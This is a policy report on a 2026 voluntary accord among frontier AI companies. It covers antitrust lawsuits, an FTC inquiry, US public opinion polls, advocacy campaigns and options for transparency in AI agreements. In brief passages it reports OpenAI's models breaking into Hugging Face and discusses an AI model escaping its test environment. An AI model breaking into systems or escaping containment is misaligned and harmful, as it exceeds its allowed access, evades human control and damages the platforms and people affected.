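Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have particular reason to worry about who writes the rules. Under the accord, companies should monitor their models during deployment. A company can do that when its model runs on its own servers, but not when an open-weight model runs on other people's computers. A monitoring standard could exclude open-weight models even if nobody intended it to. Such a standard might also be justified, since a developer who cannot withdraw a dangerous model after release arguably needs stricter tests beforehand.

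The public has no part in the negotiations either. Austin objects that executives and officials are making these decisions in meetings "closed to everyone but the people who called them". The signatories have mostly replied that the accord is a beginning and that companies must cooperate to make AI safe. Amodei's request for a law goes further because a law would involve elected legislators, but it still would not give outsiders a part in the companies' own meetings.

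Support for the accord comes from people who would prefer no law at all. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, but warns that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, by contrast, told NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the harm. Opponents of a law may like the accord for the same reason that safety advocates think it does too little, so the advocates' criticism would not necessarily reduce its political support.

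### The subscribers' lawsuit

The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. They alleged that public support by the companies' leaders for slower AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Eleven days later, executives from all four companies signed an accord committing them to meet regularly.

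The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It does not stop a company from slowing down on its own, even in the hope that its rivals will do the same. The subscribers must therefore show that the companies made an agreement. Altman endorsed Amodei's first essay within hours, which may look like coordination, but endorsing an idea in public is different from promising to act on it. The subscribers must also show that they were harmed, which is difficult while the companies keep releasing stronger models.

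An actual agreement to slow down would be much riskier, even with a good motive. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings, but the court held that competitors cannot justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

The same law could apply to a standards body. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited new members to a standards association to outvote the makers of plastic conduit. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the steel conduit makers were not immune from an antitrust suit. Gomez or an open-weight developer could bring a similar complaint if the Standards Authority wrote tests that mainly favoured its founders.

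Austin thinks the accord looks like "a soft antitrust waiver" because the White House approved the companies' meetings. That approval may discourage Trump's own officials from suing, but it does not bind private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses. Immunity requires a statute, and the Supreme Court said in a 1940 case about oil prices that companies do not gain it just because officials knew of a scheme and tacitly approved it.

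Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover talks on safety. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published a collection of views on AI and antitrust. Most of the experts who addressed a formal exemption opposed it but welcomed guidance from regulators. The companies could more safely ask the government together for legislation, because American law generally protects competitors who do so. If Congress then required every company to wait 60 days, they could all comply without an agreement among themselves.

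The lawsuit could weaken the accord even if the subscribers lose. Cautious lawyers might limit the companies' meetings to subjects so harmless that the meetings achieve nothing. If the case goes far enough, the court may also order the companies to hand over private messages about their talks. The public could then learn what executives said in closed negotiations, as it did from the leaked treaty drafts.

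### The Federal Trade Commission inquiry

The day after the signing, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed that it was investigating AI companies (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). The agency had opened the inquiry that summer. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had attended the signing, and Trump soon appointed him to a new task force that deals with the same companies.

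The inquiry covers the whole industry and the dangers AI may pose to consumers, according to BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). A senior official said it was looking into unfair or deceptive acts, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). The subscribers' case, by contrast, is about collusion. However, Austin suspects the administration wants to keep enforcement in reserve so that it can allow the cooperation it likes and punish any attempt to slow down.

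The FTC could also make the accord stronger. It has often treated companies' broken public promises, such as those about privacy, as deceptive acts. If a signatory told customers that independent auditors had checked its models when they had not, the FTC could take action against it. This would attach a penalty to a pledge that has none of its own, but only if the FTC chose to act.

*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the inquiry also covers METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. The FTC may have good reasons to ask METR for information, since METR knows a lot about the models. But the accord and Amodei's proposal both depend on outside evaluators, and few organisations can do the work. Some may hesitate to take it on if it brings them legal bills or political attention.

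### A new president, an exit or a new law

Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his successor could ignore the accord without repealing it. The Biden administration's AI policies are a recent precedent. In 2023 the administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies, and then issued an executive order on AI. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The companies' commitments remained, but the administration that had asked for them was no longer in power.

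A new administration might also see the companies' meetings differently. Prosecutors usually have five years to bring a criminal antitrust case, so talks held in 2026 could still lead to charges in 2030. Well before the election, companies that expect this may become more careful about what they discuss.

A signatory could also leave. If each of the six had a 5% chance of leaving each year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would leave in a given year would be 26% (1 − 0.95⁶). The true figure could be much lower, because the accord requires so little that ignoring it is easier than leaving. An exit would matter more under stricter terms. The remaining members of the Trans-Pacific Partnership stayed together because they still gained access to one another's markets, but an AI company benefits much less directly from a rival's audit. If one company left an agreement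 that required a 60-day wait and started to pull ahead, the others would have a strong reason to follow.

Finally, a law could replace the accord. That would be a success if the law turned the four layers into duties a regulator could enforce. A law like Anthropic's leaked draft would be harder to judge, since it would add some federal requirements but override some state rules and set a very high bar for blocking a model. Neither kind of law looked close after the signing. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that an earlier congressional report on AI was obsolete and that consensus was "elusive", according to Duball.

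States are already filling part of the gap. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Plaintiffs are also suing OpenAI under state law over its models' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. If courts and states impose heavier duties than the accord does, companies will have less reason to care about the accord, even if nobody formally ends it.

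### What public anger could change

Public anger could have the most effect in Congress. Amodei's proposal needs votes, so opponents could defeat it much as ACTA's opponents defeated that agreement. Voters who find the accord too weak could instead push for a stronger law to replace it. Polls and protest groups offer evidence of whether enough people care to do either.

Public anger can also lead people to sue AI companies, though judges still have to apply the law. The two existing lawsuits would push the companies in different directions. The subscribers object to efforts to slow AI down, while the Hugging Face case concerns harm from an AI system that the company failed to control. More anger could therefore lead to more lawsuits without a common demand that the companies could meet.

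The FTC and the White House are more exposed to public opinion than the courts are, but they have their own aims. According to Austin, an FTC official told a newspaper that the United States must win the AI race "absolutely". An administration with that aim might respond to anger about unsafe products by fining a company, but would be less likely to help companies slow down.

The companies' employees may be the most important audience in the short term. They have to carry out the commitments, and frontier AI companies compete hard to hire them. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and a former Google DeepMind researcher soon echoed the warning. Public anger could make such resignations more common, which would strengthen the engineers' informal veto.

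Outsiders can fairly easily check whether a company has kept the accord's commitment to have an external auditor. A company that never hired one would face no stated penalty, but it would give critics a broken promise that anyone can understand. The Polish government gave its critics one when it decided to sign ACTA without first answering civil society groups' questions.

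## Public opinion and campaigns on AI: would people mobilise, and for what?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast and want independent safety standards for the companies that build it. AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too quickly.

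In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,202 adults conducted on 24–27 September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Respondents also supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, by 86% to 9%. Neither the White House accord nor the planned Standards Authority provides mandatory, independent standards, because nobody can enforce the accord and three of the companies are setting up the Authority themselves.

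Both polls ended a day or two before the companies signed the accord on 29 September, so they show what people wanted from an AI agreement but not what people think of this one.

### Slower, but not stopped

Support for a pause depends heavily on the alternatives that pollsters offer. Quinnipiac gave people four options for the pace of development, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. Yet Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, found just under two thirds in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove their systems safe.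 Many people who support a pause would probably choose a slowdown if pollsters offered that option.

Required safeguards seem to be the most popular position. In June 2026, likely voters preferred them to both a ban and no regulation, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute campaigns for regulation, but its result agrees with Quinnipiac's.

The public was worried well before the events that alarmed Washington this autumn. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share who hold that view at 63% in February, almost the same as AP-NORC's figure in September. Between the two polls, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. The comparison is rough because Pew also offered a "not sure" option, which 16% chose. But Quinnipiac, too,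 found little change between March and September in the share who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

Politicians and executives changed more than the public did. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that on 12 September the heads of four leading AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours, and legislators were begging the House speaker to keep the chamber in session. Accidents and resignations may therefore matter more by persuading politicians that an existing worry has become urgent than by changing people's minds.

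### Nobody to trust with the rules

Polls show widespread distrust of the companies and politicians who might write the rules for AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of the issue. In an earlier Fox News poll, reported in *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly.

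Balara (2025) reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* that eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach but agreed little on who should regulate. This disagreement makes the demand for stronger rules harder to satisfy. Bringing officials into the companies' talks might reassure some people and worry others. Scientists would probably be the least divisive addition. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should decide on the development of advanced AI, international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations all ranked above AI companies. Few scientists have a formal role in the current American agreements.

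Americans are unusually anxious about AI, so their opinions are a poor guide to the rest of the world. Pew surveyed 25 countries in spring 2025. In the median country, 34% of people were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use, and 16% were more excited than concerned. Concern was highest in the United States and Italy, at about 50%, and among the lowest in South Korea, at 16%. A median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI, compared with 44% of Americans.

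People can support rules on AI without being very anxious about it. In a British survey published in 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. The seven-country experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people preferred to put safety before innovation. But a government whose citizens are fairly relaxed about AI has less to gain from a strict agreement, and more to lose if the agreement delays their access to the technology.

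### Opposing an agreement or demanding a stronger one

Campaigners against the investment agreement and ACTA mostly wanted to stop governments from accepting new obligations. Negotiators could have met some of their demands by deleting clauses on investor claims or criminal penalties. Most people who worry about AI instead want rules that bind AI companies more tightly. Deleting a clause can't satisfy them, because they want new duties that the companies must accept or a legislature must impose.

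Public demand for stronger terms can defeat an agreement. In a hypothetical electorate, 60% of voters want stricter terms than an agreement contains, 25% are content with it, and 15% want no agreement at all. If those who want stricter terms think weak rules are better than none, the agreement wins by 85% to 15%. If they expect rejection to lead to something better, it loses by 75% to 25%. Majority support for regulation therefore does not guarantee a majority for any particular text, and much depends on whether critics believe a better agreement would follow.

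American campaigners have already defeated one attempt to weaken AI rules. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use a budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Child-safety groups, unions and state officials from both parties objected, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Voters still dislike the idea. Overriding state AI laws was the least popular of the proposals that the AI Policy Institute tested in June 2026. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have partly overridden those laws.

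Critics who want stricter terms could also drive signatories away from an agreement. Stronger labour and environmental clauses in the investment agreement put off businesses without winning over campaigners. Similarly, an AI company that signed a voluntary accord because it required little might leave if public pressure made the terms more demanding.

### Who would oppose restraint itself?

A smaller group wants no agreement to slow AI down. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) repeats David Sacks's accusation that AI companies want to suspend competition law to "form a cartel". The conservative columnist Erick Erickson published it and says that Anthropic's Claude wrote almost all of it. The piece objects to rivals discussing their pace of development with the federal government present, and to evaluators with ties to Anthropic's investors. So this group also opposes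 closed negotiation. Publishing the companies' drafts would make collusion easier to detect, but it would not satisfy people who reject any joint slowdown.

Few voters seem to want rapid AI development without regulation. A CNBC poll, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), found that nearly 55% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulation, and 27% wanted a pause. In the Fox News poll that Balara reported, two in ten voters favoured rapid development in order to stay ahead of countries such as China.

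But opponents of restraint do not need a majority. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Open-source developers, start-ups, investors and several large AI companies opposed it, partly because they feared that developers would become liable for what others did with their models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, even though the legislature had debated and amended it in public. A small, motivated opposition needed to persuade only him. He signed a narrower law a year later.

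Opponents also have money. Leading the Future, a political fund that wants light national rules instead of differing state laws, raised more than $100 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, who later signed the White House accord for OpenAI. A company can evidently support a voluntary agreement while one of its leaders pays to fight stricter laws.

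Ordinary users might object if an agreement took away something they liked. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, that some users had become attached to. They complained so loudly that the company restored it for paying customers within days. A rule that delays an unreleased model would probably provoke less anger, since users wouldn't lose anything they already have. Restrictions on an existing model, or a higher subscription price to pay for audits, would be riskier.

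The evidence on how prices affect opinion comes from polling on data centres. According to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, a Politico poll found that 37% of people would support a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if the centre would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. Most of the drop came with the first $5. Safety standards that "slow down AI development" sound less expensive because the question about them mentions no cost to the respondent. Concern about prices could also increase support for an agreement if people thought that slower development would mean fewer data centres.

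Governments excluded from an agreement could complain that rich countries are restricting a technology after securing it for themselves, as developing countries said of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 2024 a United Nations advisory body examined seven international initiatives on AI governance and found that 118 countries took part in none of them. Publishing an agreement's text would do little to answer this complaint, which is mainly about who takes part. Excluded governments cannot veto an agreement among others, but they can refuse to apply its rules and can buy AI from companies outside it.

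### Groups that could mobilise people

Team Human, an online campaign by popular video creators, has the largest potential audience. The creators have more than 300 million subscribers, according to the campaign's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*. That figure double-counts people who follow several of the channels, and following a channel takes much less commitment than joining a protest. The campaign asks supporters to "call for a global slowdown through international agreements", and the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, will deliver their signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

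The Team Human campaign mainly objects that a few companies are racing to build dangerous technology without oversight. It does not attack closed negotiation as such, and governments would probably have to negotiate privately to deliver much of what it wants, including a deal between the United States and China. But the campaign also says that nobody should build smarter-than-human AI until "the public agrees to go ahead". Its supporters might feel cheated by a secret deal that allowed such systems, even if the deal slowed their development.

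The Center for AI Safety organised a statement in November that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. The organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. They complain that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it, and that it dropped an earlier commitment to pause unilaterally. The dispute is about Anthropic's conduct and broken promises, and closed negotiation is at most a minor part of it.

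The statement matters partly because its signatories ranged, according to The Next Web, from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. A coalition that distrusts one company may not agree on what that company's obligations should be. But ACTA's opponents campaigned against it without agreeing on copyright, and Dür's experiment on the Paris climate agreement suggests that people take notice when an agreement's natural supporters reject it.

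In June 2025 about 60 people protested outside Google DeepMind's London office over an existing AI agreement. The organiser, PauseAI, wants a halt to the most advanced AI. The protesters accused Google of breaking the promises it had made in Seoul by releasing a model without publishing its safety tests on time. They wanted Google to keep the agreement, which suggests how a protest against the neglect of an agreement might look. The protest was too small to worry a company of Google's size, but it did make a vague pledge somewhat more newsworthy.

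Trade unions have members, money and experience of strikes. In 2023 about 11,500 Hollywood writers stopped work for 148 days and won a contract that limits studios' use of AI. Pay was the larger issue, but the strike shows that people will make sacrifices over AI when it threatens their jobs, and that they may do so to get an agreement. Ortutay and Sanders report that around eight in ten Americans want the government to make protecting workers a high priority. Unions often demand a say before employers introduce AI, so they usually complain when they are excluded from talks. The White House accord gives them another reason to complain because none of its four layers of control concerns jobs.

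Some consumer groups know how to exploit a secret text. Public Citizen, which received the leaked draft of the Multilateral Agreement on Investment in 1997, now campaigns for laws against AI deepfakes. Public Citizen and similar groups could explain an obscure AI agreement to journalists, as digital rights organisations did for ACTA. They usually object to weak enforcement and to industry influence over the rules, and they think closed talks are one source of that influence.

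### Data centres and closed deals

Concern about AI has already led people to organise against local data centres. Data Center Watch, a research project, counted 142 groups doing so in 24 American states in 2025. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) quotes Tamilla Triantoro of Quinnipiac University as saying that "AI faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address". Residents object to noise, water use and higher electricity bills more than to the risks of frontier models.

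Data centres are unpopular in US polls, but the level of opposition varies. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported that seven in ten Americans opposed one locally, with 48% of all respondents strongly opposed. Quinnipiac found 72% opposed in September. But when the Annenberg Public Policy Center reported a neutral category in early 2026, 49% were opposed, 21% were in favour and 30% were neutral. Many people who say they oppose a data centre may therefore have no strong opinion until somebody proposes one near them.

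Secrecy is a common complaint in these disputes, because developers often ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements. In Tucson, Arizona, officials discussed a large data-centre project under such agreements. Journalists identified Amazon's cloud business as the intended user. Residents packed public meetings and objected mostly to the project's demand for water and power. In August 2025 the city council voted unanimously against the project, and the developer then pursued it outside the city.

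The Tucson case is the closest AI equivalent to ACTA, with closed talks, organised opposition and an elected body that had not yet voted. It also shows how easily a project can survive a veto by moving elsewhere. A frontier AI agreement affects no particular neighbourhood and needs no building permit, so these groups have no obvious reason to fight one. They might oppose an agreement that promised companies faster construction in return for safety commitments.

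### How many people would act?

AI's importance to voters also depends on the question asked. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, Saad (2026) reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest. EconoTimes collected figures from AP-NORC and Gallup. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) and PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (2026) reported surveys of people who had voted or were voting.

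| Survey | What it measured | AI or data centres | Other issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 1,119 adults, 8–12 October | Among the most important issues for their vote | AI, 35% | Economy, 85% |
| Gallup, registered voters, 1–19 October | Extremely important to their vote for Congress | Data-centre construction, 30% | Iran, 47% |
| CBS exit polls, November | A major factor in their vote | Data centres, over half | – |
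| AP Voter Poll, November | The most important issue facing the country | Part of the remaining 30% or so | Economy, about 40%; democracy, about 30% |

A third of adults is a large group, but respondents could name several issues. When voters had to choose one, about 70% chose the economy or democracy, and the rest were split among AI, healthcare, immigration, the war and all other issues. Even people who care a great deal about AI may choose a candidate for other reasons.

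The exit polls show little sign that AI changed many votes. CBS News found that most opponents of local data centres voted for Democrats, but Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centres. Most Republicans also opposed having one nearby and still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Some people may have switched their vote or turned out only because of the issue, but this comparison cannot detect that.

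Polls about protest are scarcer, so the best evidence is what people have done. According to a column in The Patriot Post, Coxon's resignation post drew 165 million views, but 76% of a sample of 3,500 accounts that reposted it were foreign. Views are also weak evidence that people would mobilise, because reading a post takes only a few seconds. No frontier AI agreement has yet drawn anything like the petition or the Polish marches against ACTA.

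### What polls would miss

A poll can find broad support for an agreement shortly before a large campaign against it. In autumn 2014 the EU's Eurobarometer survey found 58% of respondents in favour of TTIP and 25% against. Less than a year later, about 200,000 people marched against it in Berlin. The German results would have been a better warning, with only 39% in favour and 41% against. For AI agreements, too, the opinions of people in one country, profession or town may matter more than the average.

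Polls also cannot show which event will make people notice an agreement, or whom they will blame. A leak would probably do the most damage if it contradicted what the companies had said in public. For instance, messages in which executives agreed to protect their market position would anger both people who want stronger rules and people who already suspect a cartel. A leaked technical standard would interest far fewer people.

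A company could blame the accord for a price rise caused by something unrelated to safety, such as expensive electricity. People who had never heard of the accord would then learn of it as the reason for a larger bill. If they could not read how the companies had reached their terms, they would have little way to check the explanation.

An accident could strengthen or weaken public support for the accord. If an unaudited model from a company outside the accord caused serious damage, more people would probably want the accord to cover every company. If an auditor had just approved the model that caused the damage, critics could say that the companies had written rules that did not work. The accord would then get wide public attention just as it lost its claim to good results.

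## Choices on transparency and participation, and the evidence for each

Before an accident or a price rise draws public attention to their agreement, at a time they can't control, negotiators can decide what people will be able to read about it and who gets a say in it. Security is a valid reason to withhold some of an AI agreement's text, but usually only a small part.

### What an AI agreement has reason to hide

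An accord might require companies to report any flaw that lets a model escape from its test environment. If the report became public before the company fixed the flaw, attackers could exploit it. Security researchers handle this problem by putting a time limit on secrecy. Google's Project Zero team, for example, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

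Even when secrecy is justified, it puts some parties at a disadvantage. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to a model that was unusually good at exploiting security flaws. One objection, published on the competition policy website ProMarket, is that 40 powerful firms are privately sharing technical data and can secure their systems before their rivals can.

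OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists cyber offence and biological misuse among the dangers of increasingly capable models. Evaluators test for these dangers by asking a model to help with steps in an attack, so publishing the questions and correct answers would also help attackers. Another reason for secrecy, which trade treaties never had, is that developers train models on text from the internet, so a model may learn published test questions and get a reassuring score without being safe.

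Inspectors who announce their dates and methods give a company time to hide things. The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes the standard terms of its inspection agreements but keeps the detailed arrangements for each country's nuclear plants confidential. Companies also need to protect their training methods and release plans. They should hide release plans from each other and the public, because companies that know one another's release dates can slow down together without agreeing to.

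| Information | Who can see it at once | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Unfixed security flaws | The affected companies and a government agency | Details after a fix or a fixed period |
| Dangerous test questions | Cleared evaluators | The kind of test and the result |
| Inspection dates and methods | Inspectors | The right to inspect, and how often inspectors used it |
| Training methods and release plans | Officials and auditors, but not rivals | Whether the company met its obligations |

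The mandate, the list of participants, the companies' obligations and the penalties rarely need to be kept secret for security reasons. Knowing that a company must wait 60 days or pay a fine doesn't help anyone build a weapon. Negotiators may still want to hide how far they would compromise, but they should give bargaining as the reason. Few people believed that the ACTA drafts were national security secrets after lobbyists had read them.

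Someone other than the negotiators should also check what goes into a secret annex. Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that security measures for AI should spread power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and third parties. For an annex, this could mean having a few legislators and independent experts with security clearance read it and report publicly on whether it contains anything that belongs in the main text.

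### Publishing the mandate

Governments now publish their negotiating mandates fairly often. A 2015 American law required the government to publish its objectives at least 30 days before trade talks began, and the government did so in July 2017 before renegotiating NAFTA. EU governments published their mandates for talks with Australia and New Zealand in 2018, as soon as they had approved them. In February 2020, the EU and the United Kingdom published their aims for talks on their post-Brexit relationship.

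Early publication does not make a deal impossible, since the new North American agreement, the EU's agreement with New Zealand and its agreement with the United Kingdom all took effect. But these cases don't show that early publication made any of the agreements more popular. It also gives governments a reason to be vague, as participants in the TTIP debate warned. For example, one of the American objectives in 2017 was to improve the trade balance, from which readers could learn very little about what the negotiators would ask for.

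A mandate for an AI agreement could be two pages long. It would name the parties, the risk they want to reduce, the kinds of obligation they are considering and the body that will approve the result. A government could publish all that without revealing its fallback position.

### Releasing drafts and explaining refusals

Negotiators can talk privately and release a consolidated draft at set points, such as after each round. These drafts usually show disputed wording in square brackets. The 34 governments that discussed a Free Trade Area of the Americas published three such drafts between 2001 and 2003. Their talks failed anyway, largely because the United States and Brazil could not agree on farm subsidies and other trade rules.

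A copyright treaty to make books more accessible to blind people fared better than ACTA, which the European Parliament rejected in 2012. The World Intellectual Property Organization published working drafts of the treaty, and groups representing the blind attended the talks. Governments adopted it in Marrakesh in 2013, and it took effect in 2016. It was an easier case, since it loosened copyright rules for people whom hardly anyone wanted to oppose in public.

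Publishing drafts mostly helps specialists, who can find mistakes while negotiators can still correct them. There is less evidence that it reassures everyone else, and the German survey experiment did not test publishing drafts every few weeks. Publication also takes staff time and makes negotiations somewhat less flexible, because a government may find it harder to drop a demand once its supporters have seen it in print.

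Explaining why proposals were rejected is less demanding. American government agencies do this when they write regulations. They publish a proposed rule, invite comments and must answer the important objections when they issue the final version, or a court may overturn the rule. This procedure often takes more than a year, but an AI agreement would need only a table that lists each main proposal, the decision and the reason. Negotiators can explain a refusal even when the details are secret, for example by saying that a clause would have revealed how inspectors detect cheating.

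The evidence for giving reasons is somewhat stronger than for releasing drafts, but it rests mainly on the one experiment about hypothetical school decisions.

### Who gets a seat

The most detailed official guidance on public participation in international talks comes from environmental policy. In May 2005, the parties to the Aarhus Convention, a mostly European treaty on the public's environmental rights, adopted the Almaty Guidelines. The text is in the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *Promoting the Application of the Principles of the Aarhus Convention* (2005).

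Under the guidelines, affected people and public-interest groups should be able to read all the relevant documents for a meeting, circulate written statements and speak. Organisers may limit numbers for practical reasons, but only by clear criteria that they announce. They should treat people alike whatever their nationality, and help those who could not otherwise afford to take part. People should be able to take part "when options are still open and effective public influence can be exerted", and to find out what effect their participation had.

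Under the guidelines, an official who refuses to release information should rely on a specific ground, interpret it narrowly and give reasons, in writing if the applicant asks. An AI agreement could adopt that rule almost unchanged.

Governments apply the guidelines only as far as they think appropriate, and only to environmental matters. When UNECE (2007) collected reactions from international secretariats, staff at the International Tropical Timber Organization called the guidelines a good attempt to institutionalise public participation, and staff for a treaty on the Carpathian mountains found them useful. People who run meetings can judge whether such rules are workable, but their praise doesn't show that the public trusted the results.

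IEEP, a European environmental policy institute, assessed separately whether Belgian officials involved outsiders in preparing the country's negotiating positions and whether Belgian delegates promoted the guidelines at international meetings. AI talks would need both, because a small developer gains little from observing talks in Geneva if its own government settled the country's position weeks earlier.

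Negotiations can also give outsiders votes, as the International Labour Organization has done since 1919. Each member country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to its conference, and each delegate votes separately. Debating a new labour treaty normally takes two annual conferences, and many of the treaties attract few ratifications. So employers and unions can vote on treaties for a century without ensuring that governments at home accept them.

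Austin argues that any system for governing AI must at least be representative, transparent and accountable, and notes that few people have said what this would look like. Hanley and Rao (2026) offer one answer in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Both work at the Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopolies. They call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks "until real leadership arrives in Washington". They want a broadly representative standards body, supervised by the government, to set clear safeguards for frontier AI while preserving competition.

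Their body would differ from the planned Standards Authority in its membership and supervision. If small developers and consumer groups had real votes, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could not write the tests by themselves, and a regulator could reject a test that mainly hurt their competitors. American law already rewards part of this design. Under a 2004 statute, a standards organisation that has open and balanced procedures and notifies the authorities generally faces single rather than triple damages in an antitrust suit, though this protection does not extend to the companies that take part.

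Hanley and Rao propose a supervised body for the period before better leadership arrives, but such a body depends on whichever government is in power. An administration that wants to win the AI race could appoint supervisors who block any standard that slows companies down. Nobody has tried such a body for frontier AI, so the case for it rests on analogy with other industries.

### Citizens' assemblies

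A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lottery to resemble the population, who hear from experts, discuss a question over several weekends and make recommendations. In 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended relaxing the country's near-total ban on abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. In 2004, an assembly of 160 citizens in British Columbia, Canada, designed a new voting system. It won 58% of the vote in a referendum that required 60%, and lost clearly in a second referendum in 2009.

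A citizens' assembly on an AI agreement would be best at questions of value, such as how long people would wait for useful products in exchange for a lower risk of disaster. It would be much worse at deciding how to detect a secret training run. Belgium tried the format on AI in early 2024, during its presidency of the EU Council, with a panel of 60 randomly chosen citizens. The panel produced general recommendations and had no treaty text to consider.

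Citizens' assemblies are hard for lobbyists to capture, because nobody knows in advance who will be in them. They are also expensive. France's 150-member assembly on climate policy cost more than €5 million. There is fairly good evidence that assemblies can reach sensible conclusions on difficult subjects, but only weak evidence that they persuade everyone else. The Irish referendum might have passed without an assembly, because public opinion had been moving towards reform for years.

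### Letting competition authorities watch

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust action may deter AI companies from plainly beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety testing. The companies would prefer to solve this with an antitrust exemption. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), law professor Zephyr Teachout objects that the companies have also asked for their own regulator and for federal law to override state laws, and that all these requests would free them from existing law. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that request regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

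The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller thinks the companies have more room to coordinate on safety than the debate suggests. He describes several existing ways to do so, with different degrees of protection and oversight (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

One of the simplest existing routes is for companies to describe a plan to the Justice Department before acting on it. The department replies in a published letter saying whether it intends to sue. In July 2020, the department told six drug companies that it would not challenge their exchange of information about factories for COVID-19 antibody treatments. The government had promised to answer such requests within seven days, so the procedure can be quick in an emergency. However, a letter does not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

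Government officials can also attend the talks. In 2020 the American emergency agency FEMA used the Defense Production Act to let competing medical suppliers coordinate under government supervision. For AI talks, an official from a competition authority could attend every meeting with two or more companies present, stop any discussion of prices or individual release dates, and publish a short note afterwards. The main drawback is that companies may speak less freely in front of an agency that is also investigating them, as the FTC is. Using observers from a separate team who are barred from passing on technical disclosures would reduce this problem.

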